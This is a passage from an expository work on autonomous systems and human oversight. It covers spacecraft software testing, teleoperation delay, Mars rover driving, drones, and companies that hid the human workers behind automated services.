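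| "Babybed" | Remote Agent team's simulators | Up to 7 times real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
| "Papabed" | Flight-type processor, project's simulators | Real time | 10 |
| "Hotbench" | Spare flight hardware and simulators | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware and simulators | Real time | 2 |

These add up to roughly 3,400 tests, close to the 3,000 runs that JPL reports, though the two counts may not cover the same tests. Nearly half tested the planner on workstations, where the executive's threads probably ran little or not at all. Only 32 took place on the last three platforms in the table.

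The engineers could not easily have moved more tests to the more realistic platforms. The project had one Hotbench, which many people needed and was hard to set up correctly. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that they could run only ten tests on such a bench in four weeks. The bench also could not skip idle periods. The probe's first turn came about six hours into a run, so testing a thruster failure during a turn took at least six hours. The team's own simulators could skip idle periods and finish the six-day run in under an hour, but they simulated little more than message flow and reply delays.

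The lack of test time also made errors harder to fix. From January 1999, a board had to approve each correction, and it turned down 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Because any change to the code would have required another round of tests, the board often preferred to leave a known error in place and alter the flight scenario to avoid it.

The planner was difficult to test because it might have to make a new plan at any moment. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, far too many starting times to test. The team ran 88 tests around 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change. They found two more errors and estimated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 per cent of starting times. They wrote procedures so that the experiment could continue in those cases.

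### What a clean test record proves

A short calculation shows how much 3,000 successful runs can establish. Let *p* be the chance that a single run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for *p* with 95 per cent confidence, look for the value at which a perfect record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

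Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 runs without a failure, the limit is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000 runs. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but a rate above one in 1,000 would make 3,000 runs without a failure unlikely.

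The same calculation gives a much weaker limit for the ten runs on the Hotbench, where conditions were similar to flight. The approximation is a little crude for so few trials, but solving the original equation shows that ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. The engineers therefore had a tight limit only for conditions that were unlike flight.

A limit calculated under one set of conditions may be worthless under another. If the deadlock happened only when a message arrived within a particular thousandth of a second, and the simulator always delivered the message slightly later, the software would pass 3,000 runs, or 3 million, and each success would lower the calculated limit. That limit would be correct for the simulator but would not apply to the spacecraft, where the delay varies and the message could arrive within that thousandth of a second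 on the first day.

Nobody has shown that this is exactly what happened on Deep Space 1. The deadlock could have been bad luck, about as likely in flight as on the ground. But if those odds were below one in 1,000, a failure on the first flight run would have been very unlikely. The asteroid file had already revealed at least one difference between the bench and the probe that the engineers had overlooked.

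Long tasks need a much lower failure rate per step than short ones. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time and any failure ends the task, the chance of completing 1,000 independent steps is about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of finishing, each step has to succeed about 99.99 per cent of the time. Demonstrating that rate for one kind of step takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, by the rule of three.

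Repairing nine out of every ten failures before they end the task would cut the effective failure rate per step from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and raise the chance of finishing from 37 per cent to about 90. Livingstone repaired hardware faults, but it did so through the executive, so it could not rescue the executive itself, and people on the ground had to step in. This is a good reason to keep a person on call even when the automation rarely fails, provided that the machine can wait safely for help.

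### The same sum for cars

The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate that they were safe. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the limit on *p* has to be 0.0000000109, and 3 divided by that is 275 million. So the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers.

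Smith (2018), in a message to a system safety mailing list titled *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes the report's example of what this would take. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, by the same kind of calculation. Proving that the cars were somewhat better than human drivers would take longer still, and Kalra and Paddock estimate that some claims would require hundreds of billions of miles. They conclude that test driving alone cannot supply the evidence before the public starts using the cars.

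This conclusion holds for deaths, which are rare, but developers can learn about more common events, such as minor collisions, in far fewer miles. Fleets have also grown since 2016, and robotaxi companies now have safety records from public service. But the companies collected those records after release, as Kalra and Paddock said would be necessary.

Another objection is that the calculation uses only a car's mileage. A contributor to the same mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that nobody would develop such a vehicle without taking many precautions first, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence. This more realistic approach should reduce the number of miles needed if the earlier evidence is good. But the contributor adds that the simple calculation describes the best possible case, because it assumes "invariance of everything"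 between the test and later use, while car makers change their software and send vehicles to new cities. According to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, later research tries to allow for such changes, but strong safety claims remain hard to prove.

### Checking every order of events

A different kind of checking could find some of Remote Agent's faults. In April and May 1997, two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center examined part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker takes a simplified model of the software and tries every order in which the steps of its threads could run, so it finds rare sequences as easily as common ones. If an order breaks a rule the engineers have specified, the checker prints the steps that led to the violation.

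Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that this check found five errors, four of which involved thread timing. One followed the same pattern as the deadlock in flight. A thread checked for new events, found none and decided to wait, missing an event that arrived just after the check. The group recommended a critical section to prevent this, but they had found the error in a different part of the code, and the same mistake remained in the part that later deadlocked.

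After the flight, the group set out to find the deadlock without talking to the people who had debugged it. They read the program, picked out a suspicious part, modeled it in Java, and found the error with a new tool that translated Java for SPIN. More than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed had not revealed the error.

So model checking could have found the fault, but only if someone had applied it to the right piece of code. In 1997, the group spent about twelve person-weeks turning some 3,000 lines of the original program into a 500-line model, and another week checking it. Each check took the computer at most 20 seconds. Freed and colleagues think that better tools would have reduced the work and very likely exposed the error before launch. This is plausible, since the hard part was writing the model.

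Model checking has limits even when the tools are good. Havelund and colleagues simplified the program informally, and they acknowledge that they may have left out some errors. They also had to restrict the number of tasks in the model to keep the search manageable. A model checker can examine only the situations its users put into the model, so it would not have found that the probe and the test bench had different asteroid files. It might have exposed the effects of a lost message, but only if someone had modeled lost messages. The Remote Agent team already knew that the software was vulnerable to lost messages and had left the remedy out of the experiment.

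### Why managers refused, and what changed their minds

Freed and colleagues wrote in 2005 that NASA rarely flew software of this kind and that most mission managers considered it an unacceptable risk. Several of these researchers had built such systems and wanted NASA to use more of them, but they present the managers' reasons fairly. The software makes decisions too complex for ordinary programs, so it is hard to inspect and evaluate. Some of it comes from research groups, where the need to publish something new does little to improve the software's quality. The rest is custom-built for one mission, so it is first put to real use on that mission.

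They suggest that the best source of trust is a long history of use, preferably by many different people. This is a problem for the developers, because the software can't build up that history until someone trusts it enough to fly it. Builders of airliners have an easier time because they can make many test flights with pilots on board who can take over, and can cut a flight short when something goes wrong. A project with a single probe can do very little of this. By the rule of three, a handful of trials without a failure can't rule out a high failure rate, so the managers' caution was reasonable.

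The paper's main example of trust growing through use is a ground test at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a control system called 3T ran equipment designed to recycle waste water in future space habitats. 3T handled about 200 sensors and actuators and ran for 6,684 of the test's 6,768 hours. At first the engineers insisted that someone stay overnight to watch it. After three months, they decided it could run through the night alone and switched to checking it from time to time.

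The system still failed in ways nobody had foreseen. When bad data from the centre's network cut off the part that gave orders, the pumps and valves stayed at their last settings, and once a pump ran a tank dry and ruined a set of filter membranes. The developers then added timers that put the equipment into a protected state if no orders arrived for about five minutes. The engineers also wanted to be able to run individual pumps and valves themselves, or to suspend one part of the automation during maintenance. Freed and colleagues say this adjustable control was one reason the engineers came to trust the system. People stopped watching it at night once they had several months of evidence, a safe stop and a way to take back control.

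The paper recommends a similar route for spacecraft. Managers might first let the software adjust the timing of commands, then their order, then the method for reaching a goal, and eventually the choice of goals. Each step would give them some experience before the next. The Remote Agent team had planned a step like this, a twelve-hour run before the full test, but had to drop it because of the schedule.

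NASA later accepted onboard planning on a satellite that had already finished its main job. Earth Observing-1 launched in 2000 for a one-year mission, and a few years later engineers installed software called the Autonomous Sciencecraft. The software searched the satellite's pictures for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods, and could change the schedule to take another look. Scientists still decided which kinds of event mattered. The software remained in use until NASA retired the satellite in 2017, which gave it the long operating record that Remote Agent lacked.

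More recent spacecraft also make some decisions alone, though usually narrow ones. Mars rovers steer around rocks by themselves for part of their driving. In 2025, JPL tested software on a small commercial satellite, CogniSAT-6, that looks ahead along the orbit for cloud and skips pictures the cloud would spoil, all within 90 seconds and without anyone on the ground. A wrong choice would probably do no worse than waste or miss a picture, so the satellite's operators can allow this on far less evidence than they would need before giving software control of a whole mission.

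## Distance and communication: rovers, underwater vehicles and drones

CogniSAT-6 had too little time to consult anyone on the ground about each picture. Distance can cause the same problem in much simpler jobs, such as putting a peg in a hole. Engineers began to study this closely in the 1960s, when they expected people on Earth to operate mechanical arms on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator would see the result of each movement at least 2.6 seconds after making it. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) puts the delay at five to six seconds for signals relayed through a satellite.

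### Move and wait

At MIT, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan (who later co-wrote the ten-step scale of automation) asked people to pick up a small block with a simple remote gripper, with added delays of up to 3.2 seconds. An operator who keeps moving during the delay tends to overshoot, because the picture still shows an error that the last movement may already have corrected. Without being told to, most of Ferrell's operators made one movement, stopped until they could see its result, and then made the next.

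Black, a student of Sheridan's, tried the same thing with a full mechanical arm that copied the movements of the operator's own arm and hand. He delayed the operator's television picture by 3.5 seconds by running a tape from one video recorder, which recorded the picture, to a second, which played it back. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg in 360 trials, some with the delay and some without. All three moved and waited, although nobody had told them to.

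A simple formula predicts how long a job takes when people work like this:

*T* = *M* + *N* × *D*

Here *T* is the total time, *M* is the time the movements take without a delay, *N* is the number of times the operator has to wait to check a move, and *D* is the round-trip delay. Suppose someone can put a peg in a hole in 6 seconds, and with a delay of 3.5 seconds they stop to check 15 times. The job then takes 6 + 15 × 3.5 = 58.5 seconds, nearly ten times as long. These numbers are invented, but Black's tasks also took roughly ten times as long with the delay. He found that each wait lasted slightly longer than the delay, presumably because the operator needed a moment to react.

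More precise jobs require more waits. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose with the logarithm of the ratio of the distance moved to the error allowed at the end, so each halving of the allowed error adds about the same number of waits. In Black's trials, a tighter fit between plate and peg made a large difference when there was a delay and little difference otherwise.

Three students are a small sample, but later work supports the main result. *Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (2019) reports that movement time increases linearly with delay, whether the operator controls the robot's position or its speed.

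Waiting was also tiring. The students' hands drifted as they tried to hold still for 3.5 seconds, and breathing alone could move the arm enough to spoil an alignment. Black recommended a lock to hold the arm in place during each wait, which would have automated a small part of the job.

### From waiting to supervising

According to the formula, engineers can speed up a remote job by shortening the delay or by reducing the number of waits. They can't make radio signals travel faster to the Moon, so Sheridan's group tried to reduce the number of waits. If a computer beside the arm can close the gripper and tell when it has a firm hold, the operator on Earth doesn't have to check every small movement. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested a simulated arm that could make some simple decisions by itself. The operator could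 let it do so or steer it directly.

This was the origin of supervisory control. The operator still decides what the arm should do, but waits once per instruction instead of once per movement. If one instruction is enough for the peg, and the computer moves as fast as the operator would, the job takes 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 seconds.

The benefit depends on the delay. Removing 14 of the 15 waits saves 49 seconds when the delay is 3.5 seconds, and almost six hours with the typical 25-minute round-trip delay to Mars. With a good cable and a delay of a tenth of a second, it saves only 1.4 seconds, which would rarely justify writing the software and accepting its mistakes. Long delays therefore favour leaving decisions to the machine, and a better link makes it more practical to rely on human judgement.

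Machines have to make some decisions themselves because an operator's command would arrive too late. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals in 2023. One described a mission with a communication lag of an hour or more and operations that last only a few minutes, so the spacecraft has to do everything itself.

People can still make decisions over a very poor communication link if those decisions are not urgent. Steve Squyres, the lead scientist for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, has said that a geologist on Mars could do in days what took the rovers years. Mindell replies, in The Space Review's *Our Robots, Ourselves*, that speed is an odd reason for sending people, because nothing in geology needs a quick response.

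The professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for keeping people involved despite communication delays. Computers that can survive in space are slow, which limits what the software can do, and some companies want to gather data under human control before they trust a new robot. One company let people abort an operation so that they would trust the system more, even though an abort at the wrong moment could increase the risk. That choice had nothing to do with the quality of the communication link, though five interviews are too few to establish how common such choices are.

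### A rover's working day

The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, does most of its own steering but still depends on a large team on Earth. It averages about 93 metres an hour when it drives itself. If a signal takes 25 minutes to travel to Earth and back, the rover would move nearly 40 metres between photographing a dangerous rock and receiving an order to stop. So the team plans the day's work, sends the plan and sees the results later.

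On Earth, scientists choose the rocks to study. Engineers called rover planners then examine pictures from orbit and from the rover, and sketch a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They also mark areas that the rover must not enter. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that a team of up to 60 engineers looks after the rover's driving, arm, sampling and mechanisms, so the fan-out is far below one machine per person.

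On Mars, the rover takes pairs of pictures and uses them to measure the shape of the ground ahead. It looks for hazards up to 50 feet (15 metres) away, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*, and chooses a path around them towards the next waypoint. It also compares successive pictures to work out how far it has moved, because its wheels can slip. If it slips too much or can't determine its position, it stops and waits for the team. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how planners can replay a drive afterwards in a computer reconstruction that shows why the rover chose one path over another.

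The usual figure for the share of driving that Perseverance does autonomously is about 90 per cent. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) compares this with 6.2 per cent for Curiosity, an older rover. Maimone and colleagues also say "over 90%", but their own breakdown of the distance driven up to December 2025 gives a lower number:

| How the rover drove | Share of distance |
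|---|---|
| Found its own way around obstacles | 75.3% |
| Followed the team's path but would stop for an obstacle | 0.6% |
| Followed the team's path without acting on what it saw | 23.4% |

The higher figure may include stretches where the rover analysed the ground while following a path from Earth, so three-quarters is the better estimate of how often it steered itself. That is still much more often than Curiosity did, and much of the increase comes from an extra processor that handles images quickly enough for the rover to keep moving. Perseverance took five years and four months to cover a marathon's distance, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026), while Opportunity took more than eleven years.

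The team took back more of the driving when the ground became difficult. In late 2024, Perseverance climbed out of Jezero Crater up a slope that had looked easy but was loose, and several drives ended early because the wheels slipped. The planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and guessed the ground there would be firmer. They got the rover across by driving it sideways along the slope, backwards, and sometimes both at once.

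Near the top, the rover reached a 75-metre stretch so featureless that the software could find nothing to track between pictures. This stretch caused 42 per cent of the mission's tracking failures up to December 2025. After two drives had stopped there, the planners switched off the usual protection and told the rover to confirm its movement only once every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that it could still free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance, and the ground had been firm. The tracking recovered after 26 metres.

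A person had to weigh the risk here, but the rover could stop safely while the team decided. Each stop delayed the mission somewhat. On Mars, being able to wait makes up for much of the weakness of the communication link with Earth.

JPL is still letting the Perseverance rover make more decisions itself. The rover gradually loses track of its exact position, and since Mars has no satellite navigation, this limits how far it can safely drive on one plan. On 2 February 2026, it compared its pictures with a stored map made from orbit and corrected its position estimate. The first attempt failed because of faulty computer memory, but the next two produced identical results, so the software accepted the correction. Maimone and colleagues expect this to allow drives of a kilometre or more on a single plan.

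### The route that an AI model planned

In December 2025, JPL tried automating part of the work done on Earth. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, planned the waypoints for two drives, which Perseverance completed on 8 and 10 December, covering 210 and 246 metres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) says the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route. The rover's navigation software still steered between waypoints.

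People had more influence on the route than the same page suggests when it says that the team created it "without the input of human route planners". Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers had first given the model data and experience from years of driving, and that they reviewed its plans and made minor changes.

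In one place, the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level pictures showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than the model had. Anthropic says Claude had not seen those pictures, which seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery as human planners.

The model therefore proposed a route, and people corrected and approved it before the rover on Mars followed it. This is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Reviewing the plan added little delay, because the model and the engineers were both on Earth. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve the working hours spent planning routes. However, this estimate was published by the company that sells the model, and it follows two short drives. If it holds, the team could plan more drives with the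 same number of people, or the same drives with fewer.

### Underwater vehicles that learned to call home

Undersea vehicles have a worse communication link than a lunar arm in some respects. Radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. An operator three kilometres from the vehicle waits four seconds for a reply to a message, longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. The link may also carry very little information.

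A cable removes both problems. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015) describes the control room of Jason, the Woods Hole vehicle that sent its video up an optical fibre. A pilot, an engineer, a navigator and someone to log the data sat in front of a wall of monitors, with the chief scientist behind them. There was room for ten or twenty others, who argued about the images as they appeared. The fibre made it easy to involve these extra people, and they were useful to the expedition.

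Engineers expected underwater vehicles without cables to operate alone. But in *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, Guarino quotes Mindell as saying that these vehicles had better communications than their builders had foreseen. Once a ship's crew could reach a vehicle by sound, they tried to stay in contact with it as much as possible, even at a few bits per second. The vehicle still ran its survey by itself, but the crew no longer had to wait a day or two to find out how the survey was going.

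The delay formula doesn't fully explain why the crew wanted the link. At four bits per second, a small picture of 100,000 bits would take about seven hours to send, so nobody could steer by it. They wanted the link partly because they were worried about the vehicle. They had more to worry about with James Kinsey's plume-tracing vehicles, because nobody on the ship could tell whether a vehicle was acting on a decision or malfunctioning.

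When a vehicle follows fixed track lines, any unplanned turn means that something is wrong. Giving the vehicle more freedom meant that the crew could infer less from its position, which made it harder to decide whether to call it back. Recalling it would waste the dive if it was following a plume, but the crew might lose it if it had broken down and they left it alone.

Over a very slow link, a crew could learn why the vehicle had turned even though they couldn't steer it. At four bits per second, eight bits take two seconds to send and can distinguish 256 prepared messages, such as "following a plume" or "compass fault". But a vehicle with a bad sensor may report that it is following a plume when none exists, and the crew couldn't tell from the message whether following the plume was a good idea. Kinsey's objection that the vehicle lacked context would still apply.

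The same disagreement can arise on land. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, point out that a robot judges the ground from its own sensors while its operator relies on delayed and incomplete pictures. The operator may refuse ground that the robot could cross, or overrule a warning because of past experience. Feng and colleagues propose that engineers measure how well the two judgements agree, as well as whether the robot can physically get across. Their survey offers possible measures, but the case for using them so far rests on argument, and a high score would not show that the ground is passable, because operator and robot could both be wrong about it.

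### The Predator's crew

The Predator was a surveillance drone that the US Air Force later armed with missiles. Mindell told Guarino that people originally imagined it as "totally unmanned", without even a ground station, and that it ended up needing more than 150 people. This is weaker evidence of operators returning than it sounds. The Predator's makers developed it from the Gnat 750, which already had a ground station, so anyone who hoped to do without one gave up the idea early. The growth of the crew is more interesting.

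A pilot and an operator for the cameras and other sensors flew the aircraft from the ground. At first they had to be within radio range. A satellite link later let them work from another continent, but it added a delay. A signal travels about 72,000 kilometres up to a satellite in a fixed position over the Equator and back down, which takes roughly a quarter of a second. The command and the returning picture together take half a second, and the equipment adds more delay.

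The delay hardly matters when a drone is circling at altitude, but it matters a great deal on landing, because the pilot can't make one movement and wait to see the result while the aircraft is a few feet above a runway. The rule about long delays suggests automating the landing, as the Army did with its Shadow drones. The Air Force instead shortened the delay by stationing a second crew near the runway, with a direct radio link, to handle take-offs and landings.

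A rough calculation shows that most of the 150 people had jobs other than operating the aircraft. A patrol that continues day and night lasts 168 hours a week. If each person works 40 hours, filling one seat takes 4.2 people and filling both takes 8.4. Adding the crews at the runway and a generous allowance for leave and training still accounts for only a small part of the total. The rest maintained the several aircraft that took turns on patrol, ran the communications, or studied the pictures and passed on what they found.

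The link created much of this work. Operators could use a Predator to watch a single farmhouse for hours, and commanders, analysts and soldiers on the ground could all see its live video at the same time. Mindell compares the result with Jason's control room. He also reports that Predator operators, although physically safe, suffered post-traumatic stress at about the same rate as Air Force pilots who flew in their aircraft. A better autopilot would have replaced at most a few of the people in the two seats, and would have done little to help those who had to interpret the video.

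### When someone attacks the link

The Predator could depend so heavily on its link because it mostly flew where opponents had little ability to jam that link. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam satellite navigation and the radio signals that carry commands to small attack drones and video back to their pilots. Hills and buildings can also block the radio signals, especially when a drone descends towards its target, so a pilot may lose the video in the last few seconds of a flight.

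Losing the link makes *D* infinite in the delay formula. If the job needs even one more correction from the pilot, it never finishes, so the drone has to make any remaining decisions itself. Some recent drones do this with software that tracks an object in the camera image. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the drone steers towards it even if the link then fails. The pilot is in the loop only until the target is chosen, much like the pilot who fires the air-to-air missile described earlier. If the software switches to a similar vehicle that crosses in front of the target, nobody can correct it.

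Drones can also navigate without satellites by comparing the view below with stored maps, as Perseverance did with its map from orbit. This lets a drone continue to an area its operators chose in advance. Rules on lethal weapons affect how much more armed forces can automate, but jamming gives them a strong reason to do so.

Some units instead attach the drone to a long optical fibre that unwinds as it flies. Radio jamming can't affect the fibre, and the pilot keeps a clear picture until the end. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission. Its users accept these drawbacks so that a person can steer all the way to the target, instead of leaving the final approach to software.

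## Forecasts, demonstrations and hidden operators: the gap between announced and actual capability

The optical fibre trailing behind a drone shows that it has a pilot, but a video of its last few seconds of flight would look much the same if software were steering, so viewers have to trust whoever shows it to them. Demonstrations and test results can overstate what a machine will do in service when its makers choose easy conditions, don't count human help, or measure only part of the job. Some of the people who seem to have been added when the machine entered service may therefore have been involved from the start.

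### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if doctors find it too late. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google's software could give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

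The software had done well on stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), it caught 96.8 per cent of cases of moderate or worse disease, compared with 73.4 per cent for the programme's human graders. It was slightly worse at clearing healthy eyes (95.6 per cent against 98.0). But these figures exclude 4,595 of the original 29,943 images, about 15 per cent, which the grader, the software or both had found unreadable.

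A clinic can't exclude patients because their pictures are unreadable. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying the software. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Google had set the software to reject any picture below a certain quality, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' pictures. The software ran on distant computers, so slow internet connections also delayed screening. One nurse complained that her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

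At first, patients whose pictures the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This frustrated nurses when they could see no sign of disease in the picture, and some spent time retaking or editing it. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede says her team then changed the procedure. Eye specialists, whose time the software was supposed to save, reviewed each rejected picture alongside the patient's medical records and decided whether the trip was necessary.

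A short calculation shows how much the rejections matter. If the software rejects a share *r* of the pictures and reads a share *a* of the rest correctly, the share it handles correctly without help is

(1 − *r*) × *a*.

With *r* = 0.21 and *a* = 0.95, this comes to 0.79 × 0.95, or about 0.75, so software with an advertised accuracy of 95 per cent would correctly settle only about three pictures in four.

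The screening software's accuracy held up well outside the laboratory. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The software was correct about sight-threatening disease 94.7 per cent of the time. It caught 91.4 per cent of these cases, against 84.8 per cent for the specialists who re-read every image as a safety check.

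The rejections have been harder to get rid of. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked the same system after it had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu. In a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, none of the software's errors on severe cases would have prevented a referral. The sample left out photographs on which the human graders could not agree, which may make the software look more accurate than it is. The software still rejected 20.9 per cent of the photographs, roughly the same share as in Thailand.

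Human graders rejected only 13.1 per cent of the same sample, so they could read more than a third of the pictures the software rejected. Google could lower the quality threshold, but the software would then judge worse pictures and probably make more mistakes. The Indian clinics also referred anyone with one unreadable eye. If the two eyes failed independently, a 20.9 per cent rejection rate would mean referring about 37 per cent of patients for this reason alone. The real share is probably lower, because rejections were far more common in patients over 60, and both eyes of an older patient may well fail together.

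Even so, the software replaced some human work. At the Indian diabetes clinics, patients had photographs graded by the software instead of a full eye examination, so those with a clear result did not need to see an eye doctor that day. Google has since licensed the model to partners who aim to carry out six million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years.

England may divide the work in a similar way. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial systems on pictures from the national screening programme. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician calculates that the best would remove 77 per cent of screening visits from the human graders' queue and the worst 26 per cent. People would still grade every picture the software flagged and a sample of those it cleared. The review supports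 this arrangement but notes that few national programmes have adopted it, though Scotland did so early, in 2011.

### Presto's order takers

Everyone in the Thai clinics could see the rejected pictures and the people who dealt with them, but customers at some American drive-through restaurants could not see how Presto Voice handled their spoken orders. Its maker, Presto Automation, told investors that the product eliminated human order taking. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described how it actually worked in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

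Presto's own speech technology, introduced in September 2022, turned the customer's words into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and the software then turned the confirmation into speech. The software couldn't process any order without the worker. Presto began testing a better version in June 2023, but workers still had to enter about 70 per cent of the orders at the few restaurants that had it.

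Presto reported "non-intervention" rates of over 95 per cent. It counted an order as free of intervention if nobody in the restaurant had to step in, even if workers abroad had done so. A system could therefore score 95 per cent while people entered every order. In January 2023, one executive objected internally that the company was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". According to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, Presto was still claiming in August 2023 that it took more than 95 per cent of orders "without any human intervention".

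Presto began to explain the workers' role in October 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. It said they were there to make sure orders reached the desired accuracy. That was a good reason to employ them, but it didn't justify telling investors that they did not exist. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC ordered it to stop such violations but did not fine it. The rule at issue covers negligence as well as deliberate deception, so the order doesn't establish that Presto meant to deceive anyone.

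Presto later introduced a version it called Pure AI. According to Verdict Foodservice, this version used no remote workers and passed an order to the restaurant's staff when the software could not complete it. Presto's own count would then have included this help. *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* (Mira, 2025) reports that the company sold its assets in December 2024 and became Presto Phoenix.

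Presto Voice relied on human workers from its first day in a restaurant, so it is not another case of operators returning. Presto only had to withdraw its claim that the system worked without them.

### Amazon's shops without cashiers

The facts about Amazon's Just Walk Out are less clear. Cameras and shelf sensors track what shoppers pick up, so they can leave without paying at a till and get a receipt later. In May 2023, The Information reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on the system as of mid-2022. The Information's *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Feature* (2024) says they labelled images and video to train the software and double-checked some sales. Amazon disputed the number of staff but agreed they did both kinds of work.

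According to the summary in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, the earlier story also reported that the system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, while Amazon's target was between 20 and 50. The story attracted little attention until April 2024, when Amazon was replacing Just Walk Out in its large grocery shops with a trolley that scans the goods. Many people then took the story to mean that workers in India watched shoppers live and wrote their receipts.

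Amazon (2024) called such reports untrue. It said its staff label data, as staff at most AI companies do, and do not watch live video to generate receipts. In another statement, quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, the company said staff might validate "a small minority of shopping visits" when the software was not confident enough.

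A rate of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales seems too high to be a small minority of visits. The two figures may refer to different years, or the 700 may include checks that Amazon made only to improve the software. Amazon has not published a breakdown that would explain the difference. The purpose of the reviews matters because a worker who corrects a basket before the shopper is charged is in the loop for that sale, unlike one who labels the video a week later to train the next version of the software.

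Amazon could use people in this way because a shopper who has already left loses nothing if a worker spends ten minutes on an uncertain basket. But Amazon has to pay for that time, and 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could easily cancel any saving on cashiers. The company kept Just Walk Out for smaller shops, where people buy few items, and said in April 2024 that more than 140 locations run by other businesses used it. It gave a different reason for changing the large shops, saying that customers there wanted to see a running total.

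### Humanoid robots with remote operators

A humanoid robot's operator is even easier to hide, because people take the robot's gestures and voice to be its own. In Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, an ethnographer who spent a year in a robotics laboratory describes attending an industry conference where a speaker asked his robot for a hug and it embraced him. An operator in a virtual-reality headset, just out of the audience's sight, was controlling its every movement.

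At a robot race, four engineers accompanied a humanoid through an obstacle course. Two held a frame to catch it if it fell, and two steered it with a keyboard and a remote control. The project leader announced the run as the latest robot's first outing, and the camera operator kept the engineers out of the shot. In the laboratory, attempts to open a bottle failed for months before one succeeded, and that success became one second of a promotional video.

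*Behind the Curtain* concludes that machine autonomy is a performance and not a real feature. The hug and the race support this, but the bottle may not. If nobody guided the arm while it opened the bottle, it acted autonomously, however much preparation that took. The video would still mislead viewers about the robot's reliability, since it left out all the failures. A buyer can use the engineers' work before a run to judge development costs, and their work during it to judge how many people the robot will need.

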